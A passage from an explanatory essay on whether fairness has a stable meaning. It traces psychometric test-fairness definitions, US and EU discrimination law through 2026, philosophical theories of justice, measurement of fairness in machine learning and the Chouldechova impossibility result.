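As a test predicts less well, (1) allows its scores to be more strongly correlated with group, while (3) requires them to be less correlated. In Darlington's illustration, where ρ(A,Y) is 0.2, no test with ρ(S,Y) below 0.2 could satisfy (1), because its scores would need a correlation with group above 1. Thorndike's value is the geometric mean of the values from (1) and (3), so it always lies between them, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that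 (1), (3) and (4) are equivalent to sufficiency, separation and independence only when the variables are normally distributed. Otherwise, the correlation conditions are weaker.

Researchers in this decade studied the same kinds of test and mostly the same two groups, Black and white Americans, so new facts or newly protected groups explain little of their disagreement. They differed over whose claim should come first. Cleary's definition suits an institution that wants good predictions, and Cole's suits an applicant who could succeed. Cleary also treated fairness as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn treated it as a property of how someone uses the test. None of the definitions displaced the others, so the decade is better evidence that experts disagreed than that the meaning of "fair" changed.

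### Why the work stopped

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* published an issue entirely on the subject. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered two stricter conditions for a yes-or-no decision, equivalent to what are now called separation and sufficiency. They rejected both, arguing that the conditions could hold only in unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell find an error in this argument, because groups with different base rates can still have equal true positive and true negative rates.

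Petersen and Novick wanted selectors to maximize expected utility instead of looking for a fair ratio. In *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection* (1976), Petersen worked out the mathematics for cases where performance counts only as success or failure. The selector assigns a value to each possible result, such as admitting someone who succeeds or rejecting someone who would have succeeded, and can add value for admissions that reduce disadvantage. Combining these values with the probability of each result identifies the policy with the highest expected utility. Darlington made a similar proposal in 1971, in which the selector decides how many points of later performance to give up to admit a member of a particular group. Both methods require selectors to make their value judgments explicit, but don't determine what those values should be.

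Research on definitions stopped almost at once. By then Thorndike and Linn had both written that choosing between the definitions depends on values, and more statistics could not settle it. Many researchers turned to studying bias in individual test questions. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* describes this as a shift from external standards, such as success in college or at work, to standards within the test. Under this approach, a question is unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. The method was easy to apply because researchers usually measured ability by the total score on the same test, and test designers still use it. However, it cannot detect a bias that affects every question equally.

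In 2001, Cole called the results of the earlier research disappointing. In some 30 years, nobody had found an analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair, or a clear procedure for avoiding unfairness. She also observed that the testing profession and the public often held conflicting views of fairness.

### Adjusting scores within racial groups

Government agencies had to act without an agreed definition of fairness. In 1981 the United States Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, began adjusting test scores by race. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that it did so without any public debate. Each person received a percentile rank within their own ethnic group. A Black test-taker who did better than 70 percent of Black test-takers got the same result as a white test-taker who did better than 70 percent of white test-takers, even if their raw scores differed.

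This practice, often called race-norming, gives every group the same distribution of scores, as independence requires. In Cole's example, it would select 20 percent of each group. By the middle of the decade it had become highly controversial, and opponents called such measures preferential treatment of minorities and reverse discrimination against white people.

In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers most ways of applying Thorndike's or Cole's definition to a hiring test, because both usually need separate cut-offs. It applies regardless of which definition is statistically correct.

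The Employment Service had given priority to equal results for groups, whereas Congress gave priority to equal treatment of individuals with the same score. Neither the facts about test scores nor the list of protected groups explains this reversal. Congress was still concerned about group results, and the same Act wrote the rule against unjustified disparate impact into Title VII. An employer therefore had to watch how a test affected each group but could not correct the effect by adjusting scores. The Act is better described as changing the balance between two ideas of fairness than as replacing one with the other.

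### Men, women and the price of a pension

Pensions are a harder case because women do live longer than men on average, so a monthly pension for life costs more to provide for a woman. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore required women to contribute 14.84 percent more to its pension fund than comparable men. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that the generalization about women was true but held that the higher contributions violated Title VII. Many women die younger than the average man, and the Court read the statute as protecting individuals from treatment based on their sex. In 1983 the Court applied the same reasoning to a plan that collected equal contributions but paid women smaller monthly pensions.

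Both sides could say they were treating men and women equally. With separate prices, each sex pays on average what its pensions cost, much as a calibrated risk score is accurate on average in each group. With a single price, which the ruling required, a man and a woman who earn the same pay the same amount and receive the same pension each month, but men as a group subsidize women.

The European Union reached a similar position more slowly. A 2004 directive required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums, but let member states keep differences based on relevant and accurate statistics. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged this exemption, and in 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The court reasoned that an exemption with no time limit would defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment. Young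 women lost an advantage in car insurance, where they had often paid less than young men because they had fewer accidents.

In both cases, judges decided that insurers or employers could not use a person's sex even when it was informative, a view most people already held about race. Beliefs about how long women live or how safely they drive did not change. Insurers still commonly charge by age, which also predicts death and accidents. The main change was therefore in which groups are protected from accurate generalizations. *Manhart* also settled what equal treatment meant for a pension, which the wording of Title VII had left open.

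### The rise of disparate impact

The most far-reaching change in American law concerned neutral rules with unequal effects. The electricity company Duke Power required either a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black workers at higher rates than white workers. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show they are related to the job.

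People still dispute whether *Griggs* changed the meaning of discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, argues that Title VII covered only actions taken because of a person's race or other protected trait. It says the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, had already gone beyond the text by the late 1960s. Defenders of *Griggs* answer that the 1964 text also prohibits practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. Whichever side is right, the official definition after 1971 was not limited to intent. The Supreme Court did not extend that definition to the Constitution, holding in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law is not unconstitutional simply because it burdens one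 race more than another. From then on, the definition of discrimination was broader for employment under Title VII than for government action under the Constitution.

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a hiring test with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counted as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it, usually by showing that it predicted or reflected job performance. As a rule of thumb, the agencies treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In Cole's example, the minority's selection rate is 19 percent of the majority's under Cleary's rule and 78 percent under Cole's own, so an employer who followed either rule would have had to justify the test. The Guidelines thus used a rough form of independence to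 decide when a test needed justification, but did not require every employer to meet it.

The next changes mostly concerned proof. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most of the cannery jobs went to nonwhite workers and most of the other jobs to white workers. The Supreme Court held that such figures were not enough, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the gap. It also left the burden of persuading the court with the workers throughout. Congress reversed that second part in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and set out three steps:

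1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

These changes kept the same concept of disparate impact but changed how often workers could win, because when neither side can prove a fact, the side with the burden of proof loses on that point.

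*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) exposed a tension between the two kinds of discrimination. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a suit. Justice Antonin Scalia, in an opinion no other justice joined, went further and suggested that disparate-impact law pushes employers to make decisions by race, an argument the federal government adopted in 2025.

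### The federal retreat in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. On 9 June 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the commission's interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional.

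The office concluded that some disparate-impact claims can continue, but it treated unequal results as a way to uncover hidden intent. An employer should therefore be liable only when the circumstances suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Three changes follow. Employers need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. Workers must prove that the practice itself, not some outside factor, caused the unequal results. They must also produce evidence of an alternative that would serve the employer equally well.

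The office argued that because almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, an employer who fears liability may choose requirements, or people, with the racial result in mind. It reasoned that if the government may not discriminate by race itself, it may not pressure private employers to do so. It relied on Scalia's opinion and on recent Supreme Court rulings about electoral districts, including *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

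The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes a reply published on 1 July by a group of former EEOC officials. The officials objected that the office gave no evidence that employers were making racial decisions under this pressure, and that *Callais* concerned deliberate use of race in drawing districts. They also argued that a presumption in the employer's favour contradicts the statute, which requires the employer to show that the practice is job-related. The text supports them on this point, since Congress placed the burden on employers in 1991 to reverse *Wards Cove*. The officials also described disparate-impact law as one of the few legal reasons for employers to check whether automated hiring systems create unjustified barriers.

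On 23 July 2026, the Education Department stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless they were intended to discriminate, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations effective 31 July, although NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. In August, the Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the commission said such cases exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to make decisions based on race.

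In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should screen applicants with criminal records, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026). Its proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines was under White House review that month, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The official timetable projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The National Law Review quotes the EEOC's statement that its action would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

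Since 1966 the EEOC has required companies with at least 100 employees to report the race and sex of their workforce each year. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Andrea Lucas, the commission's chair, argued that the reports may encourage employers to stereotype and discriminate. Opponents replied that the agency would lose an important way to find patterns of discrimination. Every statistical criterion of fairness requires data on group membership, so without such data an agency cannot tell whether employers meet any of them.

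By late 2026, federal agencies had largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact rule, though it remained in the statute. The June opinion did not amend Title VII or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. Office of Legal Counsel opinions do not bind the courts, so an employer who relied on this one could still lose a case under *Griggs* and the 1991 Act.

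This change affects the meaning of discrimination more directly than *Wards Cove* did. If disparate impact is only evidence of intent, an unjustified barrier that nobody meant to create is not a wrong, whereas under *Griggs* it is. The dispute is also partly factual, because the argument about incentives depends on how employers behave, and partly about how much inconvenience an employer should bear to avoid excluding people. The list of protected groups stayed the same. The timing suggests that the new definition came from a change of government rather than a new discovery about tests or a new public consensus, and a later government could reverse much of it.

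### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

European law has kept a broad definition during the same period. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, regardless of intent. An employer can defend such a rule only by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The word "would" means that a claimant can succeed without statistics on past results if the rule is by its nature likely to disadvantage the group.

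The Court of Justice had developed this test in cases about women's pay. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a German department store had restricted access to its pension scheme for part-time workers, most of whom were women. The judges held that the store had to show that excluding part-time workers was an appropriate and necessary way to meet a real business need. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII, an employer would only have to show that such a policy was convenient. The standard in the 1991 Act, "consistent with business necessity", is closer to the European one.

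The two systems also protect different groups in different settings. The EU's race directive covers work, education, housing, and other goods and services. Another directive from 2000 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment and training. A landlord's neutral rule that disadvantages an ethnic minority can therefore violate EU law, while a similar rule that disadvantages older tenants does not, although national law may forbid it. This gap reflects what the member states were willing to agree on, since the definition of indirect discrimination could apply to age as well as race.

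The European concept descends partly from *Griggs*. British lawmakers borrowed the American idea for the Sex Discrimination Act of 1975, and it entered European law soon afterwards. Europe later wrote the idea into directives that bind every member state and can be changed only by new legislation. In the United States, a court read it into a statute, and its practical force has depended heavily on which judges and officials applied it.

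## Do these shifts mean that fairness has no stable meaning?

Norwegian and Chinese spectators divided the same lottery winnings differently, and American officials have changed the legal definition of discrimination more than once since 1964. These differences don't necessarily mean that "fair" has no stable meaning, because people could share a concept of fairness and disagree about what it requires.

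Philosophers interpret such variation in several ways. Contextualists hold that the right rule depends on the situation, even if the same principle underlies every rule. Pluralists hold that fairness has several basic principles, none of which reduces to the others. Relativists hold that a judgment of fairness is true or false only relative to the standards of a society or group. Rules would vary under any of these views, so variation alone cannot show which is correct.

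### From disagreement to different meanings

Disagreement by itself proves little, since people have also disagreed about the shape of the Earth. A better argument for unstable meaning has four steps:

1. Some people still disagree about what is fair when they know all the relevant facts and reason without mistakes.
2. No test that every side accepts could settle their disagreement.
3. The meaning of a word depends on how people use it.
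4. Therefore, people who apply "fair" by such different standards mean different things by it.

The premises have some support. Experimenters told spectators exactly how each worker had got the money, and the spectators still disagreed about how to divide it. After a decade of research on fair tests, leading researchers wrote that statistics could not be used to choose between their definitions of fairness. It is also plausible that meaning depends on use.

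The conclusion still does not follow, because the use of a word includes not only what people apply it to but also what they do with it and what they count as a reason for or against applying it. The philosopher R. M. Hare made this point in *The Language of Morals* (1952) by imagining a missionary among cannibals. The cannibals apply their word for "good" to bold people who collect many scalps, while the missionary applies the English word to meek and gentle people. "Good" is still the right translation, because both sides use the word to commend people, and so they disagree about whom to admire. If the words meant different things, both sides could be correct and would have nothing to argue about. The argument for unstable meaning likewise implies that people who seem to disagree about fairness do not, even though it starts from their disagreement.

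People sometimes seem to disagree only because they use a word differently. One way to check is to drop the word and see whether they still disagree. By this test, ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about more than the word "fairness", because they agreed on most of the numbers about COMPAS and still disagreed about how courts ought to treat defendants.

### One concept and many conceptions

The best-known candidate for a shared core comes from Aristotle. In *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that a just division involves at least two people and two shares. If the people have merits m₁ and m₂ and receive shares s₁ and s₂, the division is just when s₁ / s₂ = m₁ / m₂. Quarrels begin when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. Aristotle observes that everyone wants shares to follow merit in some sense, but people disagree about what counts as merit. Supporters of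 democracy count free status, supporters of oligarchy count wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy count excellence.

If one child catches nine cubes and another catches three, the formula fits both of the obvious ways to divide 12 treats between them. They should get nine and three if merit is the number of cubes caught, or six each if merit is taking part.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart generalized the idea in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He divided justice into a constant precept, "Treat like cases alike", and a varying criterion for deciding which cases are alike. He compared justice with words such as "tall". A tall child may be no taller than a short man, but "tall" keeps its meaning because it always refers to a standard that depends on what the speaker is describing. Hart added that justice is more complicated because people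 can dispute the standard even when discussing the same subject.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls follows Hart in separating the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People share the concept if they agree that institutions should make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception is a set of principles that specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Rawls's conception consists of the principles that people would choose if they did not know their class, talents or aims in life. He argued that they would choose equal basic rights and duties, and accept inequalities of wealth and authority only if these benefited everyone, especially the least advantaged. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, has a different conception of the same concept.

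Rawls treated justice and fairness as distinct concepts. He called his theory "justice as fairness" because people choose its principles in a fair situation. He also limited it to the main institutions of a society and saw no reason to assume it would suit private associations. A bank therefore cannot derive a fair lending rule directly from his principles.

The shared concept may be too thin to guide any decision. Rawls wrote that his distinction "settles no important questions". Aristotle's formula has the same weakness, because anyone can justify any division by inventing a suitable measure of merit. If one child takes 11 of the 12 treats, someone can justify this by finding a quality that the child has 11 times as much of. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with automated decisions. Data analysis finds so many correlations that almost any feature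 can appear relevant, and a system that applies its rules with perfect consistency can still do great harm to a disadvantaged group. The chapter also cites a survey of AI policy documents for the Council of Europe, which found that justice and fairness varied less between regions and cultures than other principles did, although this agreement on the words did not settle what they require.

Even a thin principle can constrain how people treat each other. Once people have settled on a measure of merit, the principle rules out every division that departs from it, including one that favours a friend. It also requires anyone who treats people differently to give a reason that others can test. Hart noticed that people who defended the subjection of women or of Black people often claimed that these groups lacked the capacity for rational decision. They thereby conceded that this capacity was the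 right criterion, and the evidence contradicted their claim. However, Hart also thought that a society could openly reject the presumption that human beings should be treated alike, and he found something of this view in Aristotle's account of slavery. The principle alone cannot show that such a society is wrong, because it does not determine who counts as a like case.

### A kidney, a job and a vote

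Hart argued that the purpose of a law sometimes makes clear which differences between people are relevant. Poverty relief should depend on need, and the right to vote or make a contract should depend on the capacity for rational choice. This suggests a slightly more specific principle, that we should treat people alike unless they differ in a way that is relevant to the purpose of the good being distributed.

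Suppose Ana has failing kidneys and no training in accounts, while Ben is healthy and an experienced accountant. Both are adult citizens.

| Good | What it is for | Relevant differences | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donated kidney | Restoring health | Medical need, compatibility, likely benefit | Ana |
| A job as an accountant | Getting the accounts done well | Ability to do the work | Ben |
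| A vote | Giving citizens a say in how the country is run | Citizenship, the capacity to choose | Both |

The same principle of fairness applies in hospitals, offices and polling stations, but it leads to different rules because the goods have different purposes. Patients are treated according to need, workers are hired for their ability, and every voter gets an equal vote. Many apparent changes in the meaning of fairness could likewise be changes in the rules and not in the principle. For example, if better evidence shows that women do a job as well as men, a fair employer has to change the hiring rule but not the principle behind it.

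The principle does not give a clear answer when people disagree about a good's purpose or when a good has several purposes. One patient may die within weeks without a kidney transplant, while another could wait but would gain many more years of life from it. Need favours the first patient and benefit favours the second, and both are relevant to restoring health. A pluralist would say that need and benefit are separate principles and that no deeper principle ranks them. People can also disagree about the purpose of the vote. Aristotle described oligarchs who reasoned as if a city were a business partnership, in which those who had put in most should have the largest share. He replied that a city exists for the sake of a good life. That dispute is as much about politics as about fairness, and a dictionary definition of fairness could not settle it.

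### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie suggested that some concepts invite endless dispute. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, begins with ordinary disagreements, such as whether a painter used oils or tempera, where both sides know what would make the claim true. People who argue about whether the picture is a work of art may also disagree about the proper use of "work of art". Gallie thought that such disputes could be genuine and reasonable even though no argument would ever end them, and he counted social justice among his examples. He gave seven conditions:

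1. The concept expresses a favourable judgment about some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can describe it differently by giving its parts different weights.
4. New circumstances can change it in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept and defends that use against theirs.
6. All sides trace their use back to an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
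7. Continued competition between them helps to maintain or develop the exemplar's achievement.

Medical professionalism fits this pattern. In *When I say essentially contested concept*, Bowker (2026) describes one camp that emphasizes doctors' autonomy and another that emphasizes their accountability to society. Both claim the physician William Osler as a forerunner, but they weigh the same components differently.

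Fairness clearly meets the first three conditions and probably the next two. The exemplar is harder to find, because Cleary and Cole both wanted fair tests but neither pointed to a model of fairness that the other accepted as authoritative. Gallie needed the exemplar to show that the sides were contesting one concept rather than using the same word for two. It is also unclear whether competition improved anyone's grasp of fairness. The test researchers of the 1970s produced sharper definitions, but Cole later called the results disappointing.

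Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, finds Gallie's thesis obscure and concludes that nobody has made a firm enough case that essentially contested concepts exist. He divides the conditions for essential contestedness into those about a concept's meaning and those about how people use it, and rejects the idea that contested concepts have a special inner structure. On his revised account, a concept is contestable because of how people use it to persuade one another when they can reasonably disagree.

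The length of a dispute is also weak evidence that it will never end. People argued for centuries about whether slavery was just, and hardly anyone now defends it. But even if Gallie was right about fairness, his thesis would not show that the word lacks a stable meaning, because it requires the opposing sides to share the concept they are contesting.

### Different goods and social meanings

The political philosopher Michael Walzer combined pluralism about goods with relativism about their meanings. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that each social good has its own principle of distribution, which follows from what the good means to the people who share it. In his view, medical care should follow need, offices should go to qualified people, and people may buy and sell luxuries freely. Injustice typically occurs when having more of one good gives people control of another, as when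 the rich buy political power.

On this view, rules change when meanings change. Walzer observed that medieval Christians made the cure of souls a public concern, with churches and priests for everyone, and left the cure of bodies largely to private arrangements. Modern Europeans have reversed this, because most of them now care more about living a long life than about eternity. In both periods people wanted the community to provide what everyone needed most, so the example shows as much continuity as change in ideas about need.

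Walzer went further and held that a society is just if its members live by their shared understandings. He accepted that this could include a caste society, if its members shared the beliefs behind it. Critics called the theory conservative, because it seems to imply that nobody inside such a society is entitled to call that society unjust. Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book in 1983, added that it gives no guidance where people disagree. Americans have no single understanding of medical care, so nobody can judge American health policy just by asking what medical care means to them.

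Walzer replied that critics can usually appeal to shared meanings. Rulers tend to claim that their privileges serve everyone, and their subjects can hold them to that claim. Once a country spends public money on hospitals and medical research, citizens who cannot get treatment can object that it is violating its own standards. People at the bottom of a hierarchy may not accept it. When members of a society disagree, Walzer thought that justice requires institutions in which they can argue their case and reach a decision.

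The reply is convincing for societies that violate ideals they profess. It does not help when the people at the bottom sincerely accept their position, and some oppression works by producing that acceptance. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer gave more weight to a minimal morality that people recognize across borders. He recalled watching marchers in Prague in 1989 carrying signs that read "Justice". He understood at once that they wanted an end to arbitrary arrests and to privileges for the party elite, although he might have disagreed with them about health care. This later position is close to the idea that societies share a concept of justice but interpret it differently.

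### Rival traditions

Alasdair MacIntyre doubted that modern people share even that much. In *After Virtue* (1981), he imagined two citizens arguing about taxes. One has worked and saved to buy a house and believes that nobody may take what he has justly acquired. The other is struck by the arbitrary distribution of wealth and opportunity and believes that justice requires the state to meet the needs of the poor. Each reasons well from his own premises. MacIntyre thought the premises were incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for weighing entitlement against need. He regarded them as fragments of older ways of thinking that had lost their original setting.

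*Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) extends this into a general theory in which accounts of justice belong to traditions, such as those of Aristotle, Aquinas and modern liberalism, and each tradition has its own standards of good argument. Nobody can stand outside every tradition to judge between them. But MacIntyre rejected relativism. A tradition can run into problems it cannot solve by its own standards, and its followers may discover that a rival can both solve them and explain why their own tradition failed. They would then have good reason to adopt the rival.

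That account of defeat requires the rival traditions to share a subject, because followers of one could recognize the other's solution only if they understood it as an answer to their own question. Ordinary people also mix the principles that MacIntyre assigned to different traditions. In the experiments on pay, people in the same country made egalitarian, meritocratic and libertarian choices, and many took intermediate positions. Someone who feels the force of both entitlement and need has a hard choice, but understands both claims. MacIntyre's argument is better evidence that some disputes about justice have no neutral judge than that the two citizens have no concept in common.

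### Relativism and reform

Gilbert Harman defended relativism by treating morality as an implicit bargain. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he argued that this explains why people think it worse to harm someone than to refuse help. Rich and poor can all gain from an agreement not to harm one another, but the rich would gain little from a strong duty to help. If moral principles come from such bargains, groups with different needs and resources will arrive at different principles. But people can ask whether a bargain between the powerful and the weak was itself fair, and they seem to be asking more than whether it matches what the parties agreed.

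Reform raises a broader problem for defining "fair" as "in line with the prevailing standards of this society". Under that definition, the Americans who called for women's right to vote at the Seneca Falls Convention in 1848 were wrong about fairness, and their claim became true only as most people came to accept it. Giving women the vote would count as progress by the new standards but as a decline by the old ones. If opinion later swung back, taking the vote away would also count as progress by the standards of that time.

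A relativist can answer that successful reformers often appeal to deeper standards their society already holds, so reform can be an improvement by those standards. For example, the Seneca Falls declaration copied the wording of the Declaration of Independence and added women to its claim about equality. This answer covers many real cases, including those where people defended discrimination with false claims about capacity. But if a society's deepest standards themselves change, a relativist can call that a change but not the correction of a mistake.

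Rawls offered another way to describe improvement. In the 1971 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he treated the injustice of religious intolerance and racial discrimination as a "provisional fixed point" that any acceptable conception of justice must fit. He thought people were much less sure about the right distribution of wealth. In his method, people compare their principles with their firmest judgments and revise whichever seems weaker until the two agree, a state he called reflective equilibrium. A new conception is an improvement if it fits the judgments that survive this process better than the old one did. The method makes revision reasonable, but two careful people could still end up with different principles. Rejecting relativism does not guarantee agreement either, because people who believe there is a right answer may never learn what it is.

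### Fairness as a quantity that metrics try to measure

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply these ideas to statistics. Social scientists often study things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status, and call them constructs. They first say what they understand the construct to be, then operationalize it, which means linking it to something observable through a set of assumptions. Income, for example, is a common but imperfect stand-in for social status.

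Checking a measure's reliability and validity helps to test the link. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. A model of teacher effectiveness did not do this for one New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom it scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity, including whether the measure covers the whole construct, whether it accidentally picks up something else, and what happens when people use it.

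In their clearest example, some American hospital systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs and enrol them in a programme of extra care. The hospitals' models used the cost of a patient's care to measure need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of white patients with comparable needs, and only 18 percent of the patients one model selected were Black. Everyone involved could have agreed that the extra care should go to the people who needed it most. The unfairness came from a bad measure of need, so explaining it does not require a change in the meaning of fairness.

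Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness is also an unobservable construct, and one that people understand in conflicting ways. On their account, equal error rates and equal predictive values measure different understandings of fairness rather than the same one. Disputes about how to measure one understanding are partly technical, such as whether regulators who want equal selection rates should compare groups by a ratio or by a difference. Whether selection rates should be equal at all is a question of values. Jacobs and Wallach worry that mathematical language hides such choices from the people affected by them.

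The comparison with measurement has limits. Repeated readings of a person's height converge on a true height if the ruler is sound, but nobody has shown that a decision has a true quantity of fairness. Researchers also have no established measure of fairness that all sides accept, so they cannot check new measures against one. The framework is therefore most useful for checking whether a metric captures a conception of fairness that people have already chosen. Jacobs and Wallach borrow Gallie's claim that fairness is essentially contested, but their advice depends only on the fact that people hold different conceptions of fairness, so Pennanen's objections do not undermine that advice.

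Later researchers have not always taken the advice. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), many still focus on building metrics before specifying what unfairness means in the setting they study. The resulting measures may be reliable and easy to use but fail to measure the right thing.

### Which political theories support which metrics?

Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, treats "fairness" in computer science as a placeholder for several ideas about equality. Political philosophers have long debated what ought to be equal, with candidates that include welfare, resources, the ability to do certain things, and standing as a citizen. Binns connects some of these debates to the design of automated systems:

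| Idea of equality | What it supports in an automated system |
|---|---|
| Equal civic standing | Equal rates of treatment across groups, for example in airport security checks |
| Equality of opportunity | Equal chances for qualified people in each group, for example in selection for interviews |
| Removing the effects of bad luck | Leaving out features that people did not choose |
| Concern with how an inequality arose | Studying the history behind unequal base rates before choosing a metric |
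| Recognition of cultures and identities | Better representation of groups in search results and language data |

Binns uses Walzer's spheres of justice to explain why a metric that suits one decision may not suit another. Most people accept a test for a job but not a test for the right to vote, even if everyone has the same opportunity to take it. In airport security, equal search rates might matter for social solidarity even if base rates differed between groups.

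These connections are looser than a table makes them look. Civic equality gives a vote to every adult citizen, while independence requires only equal rates between groups. A system that let 60 percent of each ethnic group vote would satisfy independence but would wrong the 40 percent who couldn't vote. Equality of opportunity is ambiguous. The metric measures whether qualified applicants have equal chances, not whether poor children had a fair chance to become qualified. Jacobs and Wallach mention four philosophical accounts of equal opportunity and think metrics based on parity between groups could capture one or two at most.

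Under some theories, a system can be unfair for reasons that none of the four statistical criteria measure. Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's free choices but not those that result from brute luck. They would object to COMPAS counting crime in a defendant's family and neighbourhood even if its error rates and predictive values were equal across races. Elizabeth Anderson criticized luck egalitarianism for abandoning people who choose to care for dependants and lose income as a result. Binns makes a similar point about people who stay in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it. A fair system might have to disregard their address even though they chose it, but training data usually record where people live and not why.

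## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

Within a year of the COMPAS dispute, researchers had published two proofs that a system usually cannot satisfy every fairness metric. Designers therefore usually have to choose between metrics that different theories of equality support. One proof concerns yes-or-no labels such as "higher risk", and the other concerns scores that state a probability. Both need only school algebra. Darlington's 1971 proof concerned correlations, whereas the newer theorems apply directly to error rates and risk scores.

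### Error rates and predictive value

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives the conflict from the confusion table. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN reoffend and (1 − p)N do not. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

1. The true positive rate is 1 − FNR, so the number of people the rule flags correctly is TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.
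2. If FP is the number of people it flags wrongly, then PPV = TP / (TP + FP). Rearranging this gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The false positive rate is FP / ((1 − p)N). Substituting the first two results makes N cancel out:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

This identity holds for any group in which the rule correctly flags at least one person, no matter who or what made the decisions. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, the first factor differs while the other two are equal, so the false positive rates must differ.

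Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each and base rates of 50 and 20 percent. A rule's predictive value and true positive rate are both 70 percent in each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Positive predictive value | 350 / 500 = 70% | 140 / 200 = 70% |
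| False positive rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 60 / 800 = 7.5% |

A person in Group 1 who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a similar person in Group 2. Suppose the designer responds by raising Group 2's false positive rate to 30 percent and leaves the true positive rate alone. The rule now wrongly flags 240 people in Group 2 and correctly flags 140, so its predictive value for that group falls to about 37 percent (140 of 380). Flagged people in Group 2 are then much less likely to reoffend than flagged people in Group 1.

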